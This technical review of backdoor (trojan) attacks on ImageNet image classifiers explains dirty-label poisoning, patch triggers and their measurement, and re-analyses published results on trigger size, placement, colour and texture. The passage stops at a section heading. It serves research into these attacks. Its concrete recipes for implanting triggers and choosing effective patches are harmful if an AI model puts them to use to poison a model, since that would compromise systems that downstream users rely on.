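# Trojaned ImageNet classifiers: how the size, place and look of a patch trigger affect attack success and clean accuracy

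## What a trojaned image classifier is and how an attack is measured

An image classifier is a program that gives each picture one label from a fixed list. A trojaned classifier works normally on ordinary pictures but outputs a label the attacker chose whenever a particular pattern, the trigger, appears in the picture. This hidden behaviour is called a trojan or, in many papers, a backdoor. The simplest kind of trigger is a patch, a small block of pixels that covers part of the image. In an example from *What Do You See?* (Lin, Lee and Celik, 2020), a yellow square in the bottom right corner of a harvester photograph makes a trojaned network label it "tench", a freshwater fish.

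The designer of a patch chooses its size, location, colour, shape and texture. Any of these might affect how reliably the patch activates the trojan, or how much accuracy the network loses on clean images. Published results need careful comparison because studies use different images, networks and methods of implanting the trojan, and even a figure such as "8%" can mean different things in different studies.

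### ImageNet and three networks trained on it

ImageNet is a collection of photographs sorted by the nouns of WordNet, a lexical database of English. Trojan researchers use the subset from a yearly competition, which *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014) documents in detail. Since 2012 that subset has had 1,000 classes, 1,281,167 training images (between 732 and 1,300 per class), 50,000 validation images and 100,000 test images. Each photograph has a single label even if it shows several things, and some classes are very similar, such as the 120 breeds of dog. Papers therefore often give two accuracies. Top-1 accuracy counts only the network's first choice, and top-5 accuracy counts a picture as correct if the true label is among its first five choices. Accuracy below means top-1 unless the text says otherwise.

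A digital color image consists of three grids of numbers from 0 to 255, one each for red, green and blue (Birchfield, 2026, *Introduction to Computer Vision*). ImageNet networks usually take inputs of 224×224 pixels, so one picture is 150,528 numbers. A convolutional network passes these through a stack of layers. Each convolutional layer slides a set of small filters over its input, and each filter produces a map of where its pattern occurs. A filter's weights are the same at every position, so a filter that responds to a yellow edge responds to it anywhere in the picture. Pooling layers then shrink the maps, typically by keeping the largest value in each small block. The last feature map is a coarse grid with many channels, which one or more final layers convert into 1,000 class probabilities. The network predicts the class with the highest probability.

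VGG-16 is the easiest of the three networks to follow. The layer listing in *Scaling up ridge regression for brain encoding* (2024) shows 13 convolutional layers with 3×3 filters, interleaved with five pooling layers that each halve the grid's width and height, reducing it from 224×224 to 7×7. VGG-16 flattens the last feature map, which has 512 channels, into 25,088 values and passes them through three fully connected layers, in which every output has its own weight for every input. Those three layers hold about 89% of the network's 138 million parameters.

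AlexNet, the oldest and least accurate of the three, has the same general plan but fewer layers, with five convolutional layers followed by three fully connected ones. ResNet-50 adds each block's input to its output, which allows it to be much deeper. At the end, it averages each channel of the last feature map over all positions and passes the averages to a single fully connected layer.

| Network | Layers with weights | Parameters | Last feature map | Top-1 accuracy |
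|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 8 | 62.4 million | flattened into large fully connected layers | 56.5% |
| VGG-16 | 16 | 138.4 million | flattened into large fully connected layers | 71.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 50 | 25.6 million | averaged, then one fully connected layer | 76.0% |

The accuracies are those that Lin and colleagues list for the networks before trojaning. (Their list gives AlexNet 5 layers, which counts only the convolutional ones, and ResNet-50 23.5 million parameters, which omits the last layer.)

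The difference between flattening and averaging could affect how much a trigger's location matters. In VGG-16, the first fully connected layer has separate weights for each of the 49 cells of the 7×7 grid, about 2.1 million per cell, so training can tie a label to a pattern in one corner. In ResNet-50, the final layer receives only one average per channel, which doesn't directly record where in the grid a strong response occurred. A VGG-16 trojan might therefore depend more on the trigger's location, though ResNet-50 can still respond to location to some extent because convolutional layers can pick up some information about position from the borders of the image.

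### How an attacker implants a trojan

This line of research goes back to *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which was motivated by how people obtain large networks. Training one is expensive, so people pay someone else to do it or download a finished network. They then measure its accuracy on images they have kept back, and accept the network if the accuracy reaches some threshold. A trojaned network passes this check because the kept-back images don't contain the trigger. *BadNets* demonstrated this on handwritten digits, where a single bright pixel in a corner was enough of a trigger, and on US traffic signs, where a network classified a stop sign with a yellow Post-it note on it as a speed limit sign. Two months later, *Neural Trojans* (Liu, Xie and Srivastava, 2017) described the same danger for networks bought from a vendor.

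In the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues checked that the corner they used for the trigger was dark in every clean image, so no ordinary digit could set off the trojan by accident. No corner is dark in every ImageNet photograph, so the same check can't rule out accidental triggering there.

Their method is dirty-label poisoning, and most of the experiments on patch size and placement use some version of it:

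1. The attacker picks a pattern and a target label, the class that every stamped image should receive.
2. The attacker takes a share of the training images and stamps the pattern on them.
3. The attacker changes the labels of those images to the target label.
4. The attacker, or an unsuspecting user, trains the network on the mixture of clean and stamped images.

The method is "dirty-label" because anyone who looked at a stamped image would find its label wrong; in clean-label poisoning the labels look correct.

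Stamping has a simple formula, here in the notation of Lin and colleagues:

$$x' = (1 - M)\cdot x + M\cdot\Delta$$

Here $x$ is the original image, $\Delta$ holds the pattern, and $M$ is a mask of the same height and width as the image. The multiplication is pixel by pixel, so the pattern replaces the original pixel where $M$ is 1 and leaves it unchanged where $M$ is 0. For a 20×20 square in the bottom right corner of a 224×224 image, $M$ is 1 in the last 20 rows of the last 20 columns and 0 elsewhere. Values between 0 and 1 make the patch translucent. For example, with $M = 0.3$, a pixel of value 200 under a white patch (255) becomes 216.5.

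An experimenter can vary the trigger's size, shape and location through $M$, and its colour and texture through $\Delta$. Placement is fixed if every stamped image has the same $M$, and random if the experimenter draws a new position for each image.

Training then works as usual. A loss function $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far the network's output is from the label it should give, and training searches for the parameters $\theta$ that make the total loss small. Abad, Tajalli and colleagues (2023), in *SoK*, a large comparison of trigger settings, write the total as a sum over clean and stamped images. With $y_t$ for the target label it reads

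$$\theta' = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x_i),\, y_i\big) + \sum_{j=1}^{m} \mathcal{L}\big(F_\theta(x'_j),\, y_t\big)$$

The first sum is the ordinary training loss on $n$ clean images, and the second is the loss on the $m$ stamped ones. If the training set contains a harvester labeled "harvester" and a stamped copy of it labeled "tench", the two images differ only in the patch. The only general way to make both losses small is therefore to predict "tench" whenever the patch is present. The stamped images also come from many classes and have little else in common, which makes the classifier more likely to rely on the patch.

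The ratio $m/n$ is the poisoning rate, and it varies a lot between studies. In the digit experiment, Gu and colleagues found that 10% was enough. Abad and colleagues used between 0.5% and 2%, arguing that a real attacker could hardly alter more of a large dataset. Gu and colleagues added stamped copies to the training set and kept the clean originals, whereas Abad and colleagues replaced the originals. Replacement keeps the number of images constant, but it shortens the first sum by $m$ terms and removes the paired comparison just described. At rates of about 1%, the choice between adding and replacing probably makes little difference to clean accuracy.

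Instead of poisoning the training data, an attacker can alter a network that has already been trained. *Trojaning Attack on Neural Networks* (Liu, Ma and colleagues, 2018; first released as a technical report in 2017) describes a way to do this without access to the original training data. The attacker chooses only the patch's outline and position. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the pixels inside the outline until they strongly excite a chosen neuron in a middle layer; in a face recognition network, one neuron's activation rose from 0 to 107. A similar procedure generates substitute training images for every class, and the attacker uses them to retrain only the layers between that neuron and the output, so that the neuron's activity leads to the target label. Liu and colleagues report that arbitrary logos worked poorly here because a logo affects most neurons a little and none of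 them much. Since the optimisation determines the trigger's colour and texture, the attacker can't vary them freely, and results about size from these triggers may not carry over to a plain grey square.

The third route does not change the original network's weights. Tang, Du and colleagues (2020), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Approach for Trojan Attack in Deep Neural Networks*, attach a separate module of 32 neurons that reads a 4×4 block of pixels at a preset place. The module outputs zeros unless it detects one of its trigger patterns, in which case it outputs the matching target label with full confidence. A merging step adds the two outputs with weights of 0.7 for the module and 0.3 for the original network, so the module determines the prediction when it detects a trigger and has no effect on it otherwise. On ImageNet this gave 100% attack success for all 1,000 labels and lowered accuracy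 by 0.1 percentage points. A 4×4 patch covers about 0.02% of the 299×299 inputs they used, far less than the patches in most poisoning studies. This success isn't really evidence that tiny patches suffice in general, because the module only has to detect patterns in raw pixels at one known place, whereas a poisoned network has to detect the trigger with the same weights it uses to classify ordinary images. Gu, Liu and colleagues, in *BadNets* (the 2019 journal version), had considered a parallel network of this kind but ruled it out for their setting, because there the user specifies the architecture and would notice the extra parts.

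### Attack success and clean accuracy

Two numbers describe a trojaned network. The attack success rate is the share of stamped test images that the network assigns to the target label:

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[F_{\theta'}(x'_i) = y_t\big]$$

where the bracket counts 1 if the two labels agree and 0 if they don't. Lin and colleagues call the same quantity the misclassification rate. Clean accuracy is the share of unstamped test images that the trojaned network classifies correctly. Neither number means much alone. A network that answered "tench" to every picture would have an attack success rate of 100%, and a clean accuracy of 0.1%.

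The attack success rate has a floor above zero if the test set includes images that already belong to the target class. On ImageNet, these are 50 of the 50,000 validation images, so the floor is about 0.1% and can be ignored. On a dataset with ten classes, it is about 10%. Abad and colleagues report success rates of "around 10%" for several weak settings on MNIST and CIFAR-10, which both have ten classes. The most natural reading is that the attack did not work at all in those settings.

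The clean accuracy drop is the clean accuracy of an untouched network minus that of the trojaned one. In the traffic sign experiment of Gu and colleagues, the untouched network averaged 90.0%. The trojaned networks averaged 89.3% with a yellow square as the trigger, 87.1% with a picture of a bomb and 90.2% with a picture of a flower, which gives drops of 0.7, 2.9 and −0.2 points. The negative drop is weak evidence that the flower improved accuracy, because two networks trained in the same way on the same data rarely have identical accuracy. When Abad and colleagues trained clean VGG networks on CIFAR-10 five times, the spread was about half a point. Drops of a few tenths of a point from single runs are therefore mostly noise.

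Average clean accuracy can also hide a large drop in one class. In the bomb trigger attack, whose target label was "speed limit", accuracy on clean speed limit signs fell from 88.3% to 76.3%, four times the average drop. On ImageNet, the same could happen to one of the 1,000 classes without visibly changing the average.

### Why stamped images must also go to an untouched network

A classifier may fail on a patched image even without a trojan, because the patch covers part of the object. To separate the two effects, Gu and colleagues put a yellow square, roughly the size of a Post-it note, on traffic signs and tested both an untouched network and one trained to give random wrong answers when the square was present. The untouched network's accuracy fell from 90.0% to 82.0% overall, and from 88.3% to 72.6% on speed limit signs. The trojaned network's accuracy on the stamped signs was 1.3%.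 The trojan clearly worked, but testing only the trojaned network would have attributed to the trojan several points of damage that the sticker does by itself. Liu and colleagues found a smaller effect of the same kind in a network that infers gender from faces, where stamping the images lowered accuracy from 76.7% to 74.8% without any trojan.

How much this matters on ImageNet depends on the patch's size and place. According to Russakovsky and colleagues, the object fills 35.8% of the image in the average class, or about a 134×134 square of a 224×224 input. A 60×60 patch that lands entirely on such an object hides a fifth of it, while a 20×20 patch hides about 2%. Patches in a corner will often miss the object, and randomly placed ones will hit it more often. Comparing the two placements therefore mixes the trojan's effect with the effect of covering the object, unless a network without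 the trojan is used as the baseline.

The confound affects some measures more than others. If a study counts any wrong answer on a stamped image as a success, errors caused by the patch covering part of the image directly inflate the result. If it counts only the target label, these errors should scatter over the other 999 ImageNet classes and seldom land on the target. With only three classes of traffic sign, some will almost certainly land on it. Optimised triggers like those of Liu and colleagues also need the check because their pixels were tuned to excite the original network and might push it towards some answers before any retraining.

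### Side share and area share

Papers give a patch's size in pixels, as a share of the image's width, or as a share of its area. For a square patch on a square image the area share is the square of the side share, so the two numbers drift far apart for small patches. Lin and colleagues used squares of 20, 40 and 60 pixels:

| Square on a 224×224 image | Side share | Area share |
|---|---|---|
| 20×20 pixels | 8.9% | 0.8% |
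| 40×40 pixels | 17.9% | 3.2% |
| 60×60 pixels | 26.8% | 7.2% |

A square patch of "8%" is 18 pixels wide if the percentage refers to side length and 63 pixels wide if it refers to area. The second patch covers more than twelve times the area of the first.

Published papers use both definitions of trigger size. Abad and colleagues define it by width and height and test 4%, 6% and 8%. Liu and colleagues define it by share of the image area and test 4%, 7% and 10%. Abad and colleagues list Liu and colleagues' figures in the "trigger size" column of a survey table, with no unit, and say their own three sizes cover most of those in the literature. Those three sizes take up only 0.16%, 0.36% and 0.64% of the image area. The largest has less than a sixth of the area of the smallest patch in Liu and colleagues, and is slightly smaller than the smallest one in Lin and colleagues. A study that finds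 8% barely enough may therefore not contradict one that finds 4% already works, because the first may be measuring side length and the second area.

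## ImageNet networks trojaned by an attacker who controls training

Lin and colleagues made 36 trojaned ImageNet classifiers, twelve each from VGG-16, ResNet-50 and AlexNet, and varied the patch's size, placement, colour, shape and texture. They wanted to test saliency methods, most of which failed to pick out the whole trigger, so they report the attack results in only two small tables and a few sentences. Training this many ImageNet networks takes a lot of computing time. Tang and colleagues, for example, ran ordinary poisoning on traffic signs and faces but skipped it on ImageNet because retraining would have taken too long.

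Half of the 36 networks have one target label, and their trigger is a grey square. The other half have eight target labels, each with its own patch.

### The training procedure

Lin and colleagues start with networks already trained to classify ImageNet and train them further. The training program poisons a new random share α of the images in each batch, so the same photograph can appear stamped in one pass through the data and clean in the next. The network can therefore train on both versions, as it would if stamped copies were added to the data. An attacker who can only supply altered images has to decide in advance which ones carry the patch.

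The value of α is unknown. The 2020 preprint does not mention a poisoning rate. In the 2021 version, published at the data mining conference KDD, Lin and colleagues add pseudocode that takes α and the number of training passes as inputs, but give neither value. The instructions for the study's public code, yslin013's *evalxai*, don't list a setting for α either. This matters because a success rate of 98% is much less impressive if half of the training images carried the patch than if 1% did. The accuracy and success figures are identical in the two versions.

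### One target label and a grey square

The target in the 18 single-target networks is class 0, "tench" in the usual ordering of the ImageNet classes. The grey square is 20, 40 or 60 pixels wide and sits either in the bottom right corner or at a random position. Each network is tested with the placement used in its training, so networks trained on corner patches are tested only on corner patches. Each row below describes three networks, one of each type, and the first row gives the accuracies before trojaning.

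| Placement | Square | VGG-16: clean accuracy | VGG-16: attack success | ResNet-50: clean accuracy | ResNet-50: attack success | AlexNet: clean accuracy | AlexNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untouched network | none | 71.7% | – | 76.0% | – | 56.5% | – |
| Corner | 20×20 | 70% | 98% | 72% | 100% | 44% | 99% |
| Corner | 40×40 | 70% | 99% | 71% | 100% | 50% | 99% |
| Corner | 60×60 | 70% | 100% | 77% | 100% | 50% | 99% |
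| Random | 20×20 | 69% | 91% | 68% | 99% | 42% | 82% |
| Random | 40×40 | 70% | 98% | 73% | 99% | 50% | 98% |
| Random | 60×60 | 70% | 99% | 74% | 99% | 50% | 100% |

With the trigger in the corner, all nine networks classify 98–100% of stamped images as the target label. Even the smallest square, which is 20 pixels wide and covers 0.8% of the image, succeeds so often that a bigger one could barely do better. Any larger effect of size would have to appear below 20 pixels, and Lin and colleagues did not test squares that small.

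Random placement makes a difference only for the smallest square, where success is 99% on ResNet-50, 91% on VGG-16 and 82% on AlexNet. At 40 pixels all three networks are back at 98% or 99%, and going to 60 pixels adds two points at most. Lin and colleagues conclude that larger triggers at fixed positions give higher success, which is true on average, but the relationship is less steady than that suggests. Size and placement seem to substitute for each other. A small patch works if its position is fixed, while a plain grey square at an unknown position needs to cover more of the image, with the threshold somewhere between 0.8% and 3.2% of the area.

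Covering the object is unlikely to explain the lower success of small random patches. A patch that lands on the harvester removes some of the evidence for "harvester", which should help the trojan if it has any effect. A 20-pixel square is also too small to hide much.

The order of the three networks fits the difference between flattening and averaging described earlier. Moving the 20-pixel square from the corner to random positions costs ResNet-50 one point of success, but it costs VGG-16 seven points and AlexNet 17. This is weak support, since the networks differ in many other ways. AlexNet's first layer, for instance, moves its filters across the image in steps of four pixels, so a 20-pixel square occupies only about five steps in each direction, and the network may simply lose much of the detail. (AlexNet also resists trojans in experiments on smaller images, where the experimenters froze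 some of its layers.)

### Clean accuracy compared with the untouched networks

Lin and colleagues write that the single-target networks lose no significant clean accuracy. This is about right for VGG-16, where five of the six networks lose 1.7 points and the other loses 2.7. The ResNet-50 results vary more. Five networks lose between 2 and 8 points, and the one with the 60-pixel corner square scores 77%, a point above the untouched network.

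The claim is wrong for AlexNet. Accuracy falls from 56.5% to 50% in four of the six networks, and to 44% and 42% in the two with 20-pixel squares. The network at 42% gives about a quarter fewer correct answers than before, and a user who compared it with AlexNet's published accuracy would notice the drop.

It's less clear that the trojan caused all of this. The study has no control network that had the same additional training without stamped images, and additional training can itself lower accuracy if the learning rate is poorly chosen. The four AlexNets at exactly 50% look suspicious because their triggers cover two sizes and both placements. If the trigger were responsible, such different triggers would probably not have produced the same number four times.

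More likely, the additional training lowered AlexNet's accuracy by about 6.5 points regardless of the patch, and the 20-pixel squares lowered it by another 6 to 8.

Small patches seem to damage clean accuracy more than large ones. Averaged over the two placements, ResNet-50's clean accuracy is 70% with the 20-pixel square, 72% with the 40-pixel one and 75.5% with the 60-pixel one. AlexNet's is 43%, 50% and 50%, and VGG-16's barely changes. This may be because a small grey square resembles things in ordinary photographs, so the network has to change more of its filters to tell the two apart. But each setting has only one network, and the ResNet-50 trend depends heavily on a single score of 77%.

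How seriously to take that 77% depends on the number of test images. A share $p$ measured on $n$ images has a standard error of

$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

The standard error of an accuracy near 70% is about 4.6 points when measured on 100 images and 0.2 points on 50,000. A hundred images would be too few to distinguish a network at 77% from one at 76%, and even AlexNet's fall to 50% would be only 1.3 standard errors. If the tests used 50,000 images, choosing different photographs would hardly change any of the figures.

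Lin and colleagues probably measured clean accuracy and attack success on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, though neither version of the paper confirms this. They used the sample of 100 validation images mentioned in the paper for the saliency tests. In the code by yslin013, one program trains a network and measures both on the main ImageNet folder, which includes the validation set, while a second program runs the saliency tests on a separate folder. The two-decimal figures in the tables are consistent with either 100 or 50,000 images.

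If accuracy was measured on 50,000 images, the one-point gain is too large to be sampling error, but it could still come from chance differences between training runs. The ResNet-50 with a 40-pixel corner square scores 71% and the one with a 60-pixel corner square scores 77%, and it's hard to see why a larger square would improve accuracy that much on images that contain no patch. The two runs may have stopped at different stages of training, for example.

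The main result on attack success is less likely to be due to sampling error. Even if only 100 images were tested, AlexNet's drop from 99% with the trigger in the corner to 82% at random positions would be more than four standard errors, and VGG-16's drop from 98% to 91% would be about two.

### Eight target labels with different colours, shapes or textures

The other 18 networks each have eight target labels, classes 0 to 7. In the usual ordering these are tench, goldfish, three sharks, two rays and a rooster. Eight patches differ in colour, shape or texture, and each should make the network predict a different target label. This is harder than the single-target task because the network must identify the patch as well as detect it. A network that always detected a patch but guessed which one it was would score 12.5%.

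| Placement | Patches differ in | VGG-16: clean accuracy | VGG-16: attack success | ResNet-50: clean accuracy | ResNet-50: attack success | AlexNet: clean accuracy | AlexNet: attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Corner | texture | 69% | 90% | 72% | 98% | 48% | 91% |
| Corner | colour | 65% | 99% | 70% | 98% | 41% | 96% |
| Corner | shape | 64% | 92% | 62% | 94% | 44% | 36% |
| Random | texture | 67% | 92% | 70% | 99% | 45% | 73% |
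| Random | colour | 67% | 81% | 62% | 86% | 46% | 47% |
| Random | shape | 67% | 81% | 63% | 87% | 41% | 62% |

The best kind of patch depends on the placement. In the corner, colour patches succeed 96–99% of the time and do at least as well as texture patches on every network. At random positions, texture is best on every network. Compared with the corner, the success rate of colour patches falls by 18 points on VGG-16, 12 on ResNet-50 and 49 on AlexNet, while that of texture patches does not fall on VGG-16 or ResNet-50. A plausible explanation is that photographs contain many red and blue regions, so a coloured square is only distinctive when its position is fixed, whereas an unusual texture is distinctive anywhere and small convolutional filters are good at detecting it.

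Shape has the lowest average attack success and clean accuracy of the three. The lowest figure in the table is AlexNet's 36% with shapes in the corner. AlexNet reaches 62% with shapes at random positions, even though that should be harder. The gap is too large to be sampling error, even with 100 images, so I think a training run went badly, but a second run would be needed to check.

Lin and colleagues observe that using eight labels instead of one lowers both attack success and clean accuracy, and that AlexNet's accuracy suffers substantially. AlexNet ends up with the lowest accuracy, at 44.2% on average, but it lost 8.9 points with a single label and only 3.5 more with eight. Going from one label to eight lowered VGG-16's accuracy by about the same amount (3.3 points) and ResNet-50's by more (6.0 points).

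Even these comparisons are uncertain, because the size of the multi-target patches is unclear. Lin and colleagues give it as 60×60 pixels in a figure and its description, but as 20×20 in the discussion of their saliency results. The preprint has the same mismatch. The smaller size seems more likely, because they use it to explain why fewer pixels stayed altered after an attempt to erase the trigger, and a 20×20 patch has a ninth of the area of a 60×60 one.

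How much the eight target labels reduce clean accuracy depends on how wide the multi-target patches were. AlexNet's single-target networks average 43% clean accuracy with 20-pixel squares and 50% with 60-pixel squares. The additional labels therefore did not reduce AlexNet's clean accuracy if the multi-target patches were 20 pixels wide, but reduced it by about six points if they were 60 pixels wide. The single-target networks also used only grey squares, unlike the multi-target networks.

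Tang and colleagues varied the number of labels more directly. They used ordinary dirty-label poisoning on smaller tasks and increased the number of target labels from one to eight:

| Target labels | Traffic signs: attack success | Traffic signs: accuracy drop | Faces: attack success | Faces: accuracy drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.4% | 0.3 points | 98.4% | 3.4 points |
| 2 | 96.5% | 0.5 points | 87.9% | 4.4 points |
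| 4 | 67.8% | 1.0 points | 76.2% | 4.7 points |
| 8 | 52.3% | 2.4 points | 57.1% | 5.9 points |

These drops in attack success are much larger than those of VGG-16 and ResNet-50 on ImageNet. Tang and colleagues suggest that the amount of poisoned data caused them. They used stamped images equal to 20% of the training set for one label, and at that rate eight labels would need more stamped images than there are clean ones. Their own added module, which requires no retraining, kept attack success at 100% throughout. So the drop depends heavily on how the trojan is implanted, as well as on the number of labels.

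### Is there a trade-off, and does fixed placement help?

Lin and colleagues draw two general conclusions from the multi-target results. The first is that networks with higher clean accuracy tend to have lower attack success. If so, the two measures should be negatively correlated within each network type. The correlations recomputed from the table are −0.4 for VGG-16, +0.8 for ResNet-50 and almost exactly zero for AlexNet. Each is based on only six networks, so it has to be beyond about ±0.81 to be significant at the usual 5% level. Only the ResNet-50 correlation is significant, and it is positive, contrary to the claim. Pooling all 18 networks gives +0.6, mostly because AlexNet is low on both measures.

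The claim does fit one comparison, between texture and colour triggers in the corner. Replacing textures with colours there raises success by 9 points and lowers clean accuracy by 4 on VGG-16, and raises success by 5 and lowers clean accuracy by 7 on AlexNet. On ResNet-50, success stays the same and clean accuracy falls by 2. But when triggers are placed at random positions, replacing textures with shapes lowers success on all three networks without improving clean accuracy.

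For any one trigger, attack success can still trade off against clean accuracy. An attacker who puts more weight on the stamped images during training should get higher success and lower clean accuracy, and testing this requires varying the weight while keeping the patch the same. *Programmable Neural Network Trojan for Pre-Trained Feature Extractor* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2019) reports this effect for the trojan described below. The trade-off need not hold between different patches, because a patch that is easy to recognise can be better on both measures.

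The second conclusion is that fixed placement generally improves both success and clean accuracy. The averages over the three kinds of patch are:

| Network | Clean accuracy, corner | Clean accuracy, random | Attack success, corner | Attack success, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 66.0% | 67.0% | 93.7% | 84.7% |
| ResNet-50 | 68.0% | 65.0% | 96.7% | 90.7% |
| AlexNet | 44.3% | 44.0% | 74.3% | 60.7% |

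The claim about attack success holds on average in all three networks, by 6 to 14 points, although random placement gives higher success in three of the nine individual pairs. The evidence on clean accuracy is poor. VGG-16 is slightly more accurate with random placement, AlexNet shows practically no difference, and ResNet-50's three-point difference in the claimed direction comes mainly from the colour patches.

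### Trojans with 1,000 possible targets

Ji and colleagues built an early trojan that could make a network output any of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. They trained a second network, a generator, to turn a photograph of the target class into a small patch, rather than using a fixed list of patches. To make the trojaned network output "guinea pig", the attacker gives the generator a photograph of a guinea pig and stamps the resulting patch at a random place in another picture.

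The generator and the classifier's convolutional layers learn together, while the fully connected layers stay as they were. Writing $F$ for the convolutional layers, $C$ for the fully connected ones, $G$ for the generator and $W$ for stamping, training minimises

$$(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}\big[C(F(x)),\,y\big] + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}\big[C(F(W[x,\,G(x')])),\,y'\big]$$

where $x$ is an ordinary photograph with label $y$, and $x'$ is a photograph of the target with label $y'$. The two terms correspond to the clean and stamped sums in ordinary poisoning. Ji and colleagues set the weight $\lambda$ to 0.001 at first and lowered it later in training to recover clean accuracy. A lower weight reduced the accuracy loss but also reduced attack success significantly, which is the trade-off mentioned above.

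| Network | Clean accuracy before | Clean accuracy after | Top-1 attack success | Top-5 attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 73.37% | 72.38% | 50.27% | 75.87% |
| ResNet-50 | 76.15% | 73.88% | 37.55% | 65.34% |
| MobileNet-V2 | 71.81% | 69.32% | 31.04% | 57.64% |

(MobileNet-V2 is a small network designed for phones.)

A success rate of 50% is well below the 98–100% of a single-target corner patch, but the task is much harder, and chance level is 0.1%. Ji and colleagues also argue that success can't exceed the classifier's own accuracy, since a network that fails to recognise the guinea pig in the target photograph won't output "guinea pig" for a patch made from it. By that reasoning, VGG-16 reached about 70% of its maximum possible success rate. The argument is a little loose, because the generator processes the target photograph with its own ResNet-50 and could in principle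 identify some animals that the attacked network misclassifies. An attacker could also pick a clear photograph of the target, whereas the test drew photographs at random.

Lin and colleagues found ResNet-50 easier to trojan than VGG-16, while Ji and colleagues found it harder. Ji and colleagues attribute their result to size, arguing that a large network such as VGG-16 has more spare capacity to learn the trojan. But most of VGG-16's parameters are in its fully connected layers, which they did not train. Its convolutional layers have roughly 15 million parameters, compared with 23.5 million in ResNet-50. Parameter count alone therefore can't explain the result, though VGG-16's filters might still be more redundant.

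They also tested whether the trojan survives transfer learning by keeping the trojaned convolutional layers of VGG-16 and training new fully connected layers to recognise five kinds of flower. Accuracy on clean flowers was 91.56%, against 91.70% with untouched layers. Attack success was 38.15%, while an untouched network gave the target label to 3.14% of the stamped images, so nearly all of the success comes from the trojan. The patch alone lowered the untouched network's accuracy from 91.70% to 87.24%.

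Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum (2023) later reached much higher success with as many targets in *Universal Backdoor Attacks*. They trained ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, from scratch on ImageNet with all 1,000 classes as targets. Their attacker can only alter training images and labels, and so is weaker than the others in this section. Each class has its own patch in the top left corner, a grid of 30 black or white squares covering 3.8% of the image. Classes with similar features in a pretrained network get similar grids, so learning one class's patch helps ResNet-18 learn others.

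The attack succeeded 80.1% of the time on average with 2,000 altered images (two per class, or 0.16% of the training set) and 95.5% with 5,000. For comparison, Schneider and colleagues gave each class an unrelated grid of random colours, with the same size and position. These triggers succeeded 0.1% of the time with 2,000 altered images, 2.1% with 5,000 and 100% with 8,000. Clean accuracy stayed around 69% in every case, about the same as an untouched network's. An attack can therefore target a thousand classes without lowering success or accuracy, given enough altered images or well-chosen patterns.

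The sudden jump from 2.1% to 100% is also a reason to be cautious about single runs. The network learned the random grids only late in training, after about 70 passes through the data, so the attack could have failed if training had stopped slightly earlier. Averages can also mislead. With 2,000 altered images and the related grids, the median class had 98% success while at least one class had 0%. AlexNet's 36% with corner shapes could mean that three of the eight shapes nearly always worked and the other five nearly always failed.

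Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, also attack a ResNet. They report up to 91.3% success across all 1,000 classes with 0.16% of the training images altered. Their trigger is a faint pattern over the whole picture, so their results can't be compared directly with those for patches of a given size.

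## Factorial experiments on smaller images

Lin and colleagues trained one network per setting and used squares at least 20 pixels wide. Abad and colleagues used small images, on which networks train much faster, so they could test smaller patches and repeat every setting five times. They varied the patch's size, location and colour together with the poisoning rate.

Many studies change one factor at a time, for example by testing several sizes of white square in the same corner. With three sizes, five locations, three colours and four poisoning rates, that approach needs 12 settings for each network and dataset. A factorial experiment tests every combination, here 180 settings. This is useful if the effect of one factor depends on another, which statisticians call an interaction. For example, if an experimenter stamps black squares in the corners of handwritten digits on a black background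 and varies only the size, none of the squares will work because they match the background. The experimenter might wrongly conclude that size doesn't matter.

For two factors with two values each, the interaction is

$$I = S_{11} - S_{10} - S_{01} + S_{00}$$

where $S_{00}$ is the attack success rate before any change, $S_{10}$ and $S_{01}$ are the rates after changing one factor, and $S_{11}$ is the rate after changing both. If the two effects simply add up, $I$ is zero.

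GoogLeNet, one of the networks, shows how far $I$ can be from zero. On small colour photographs, a small black patch in a corner succeeded about 10% of the time, a larger black patch over 80%, and a small white patch almost 90%. If the gains from size and colour added up, a large white patch would succeed 160% of the time. Since success can't exceed 100%, $I$ is −60 points or lower. These figures are approximate, and the poisoning rates may not match exactly. Varying only size would not have shown that changing the colour could produce a similar gain.

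### Datasets, networks and frozen layers

Abad and colleagues used three datasets. MNIST contains 70,000 greyscale images of handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 colour photographs in ten classes, and TinyImageNet contains 120,000 photographs from 200 ImageNet classes. The networks need a minimum input size, so all images were enlarged, and the same side share means a different number of pixels on each dataset:

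| Dataset | Original width | Enlarged width | 4% patch | 6% patch | 8% patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 28 pixels | 64 pixels | about 3 pixels | about 4 pixels | about 5 pixels |
| CIFAR-10 | 32 pixels | 128 pixels | about 5 pixels | about 8 pixels | about 10 pixels |
| TinyImageNet | 64 pixels | 224 pixels | about 9 pixels | about 13 pixels | about 18 pixels |

The four networks are AlexNet, VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, whose design won the 2014 ImageNet competition. VGG-19 and ResNet-152 are deeper relatives of VGG-16 and ResNet-50. All four start with weights learned on ImageNet, and training changes only a small part of them. In VGG-19, ResNet-152 and GoogLeNet, that part is the last fully connected layer and the batch-normalisation layers, which rescale the output of each convolutional filter. The filters themselves stay frozen. (AlexNet needed a different arrangement,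 described below.)

This form of transfer learning simulates a victim who downloads a clean network and adapts it to a dataset that an attacker has poisoned. The attacker can alter up to 2% of the images and their labels but has no other influence on training, and is therefore much weaker than the attacker in Lin and colleagues' experiments.

Every patch is a plain square in the centre or one of the four corners. It is black, white or a shade of green that Abad and colleagues chose at random. They report 11,120 trojaned networks, but that figure seems to include green patches on MNIST, which they left out because the digits are greyscale. The real total is probably 9,920, including 320 networks with triggers that cover the whole image.

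### Size and poisoning rate

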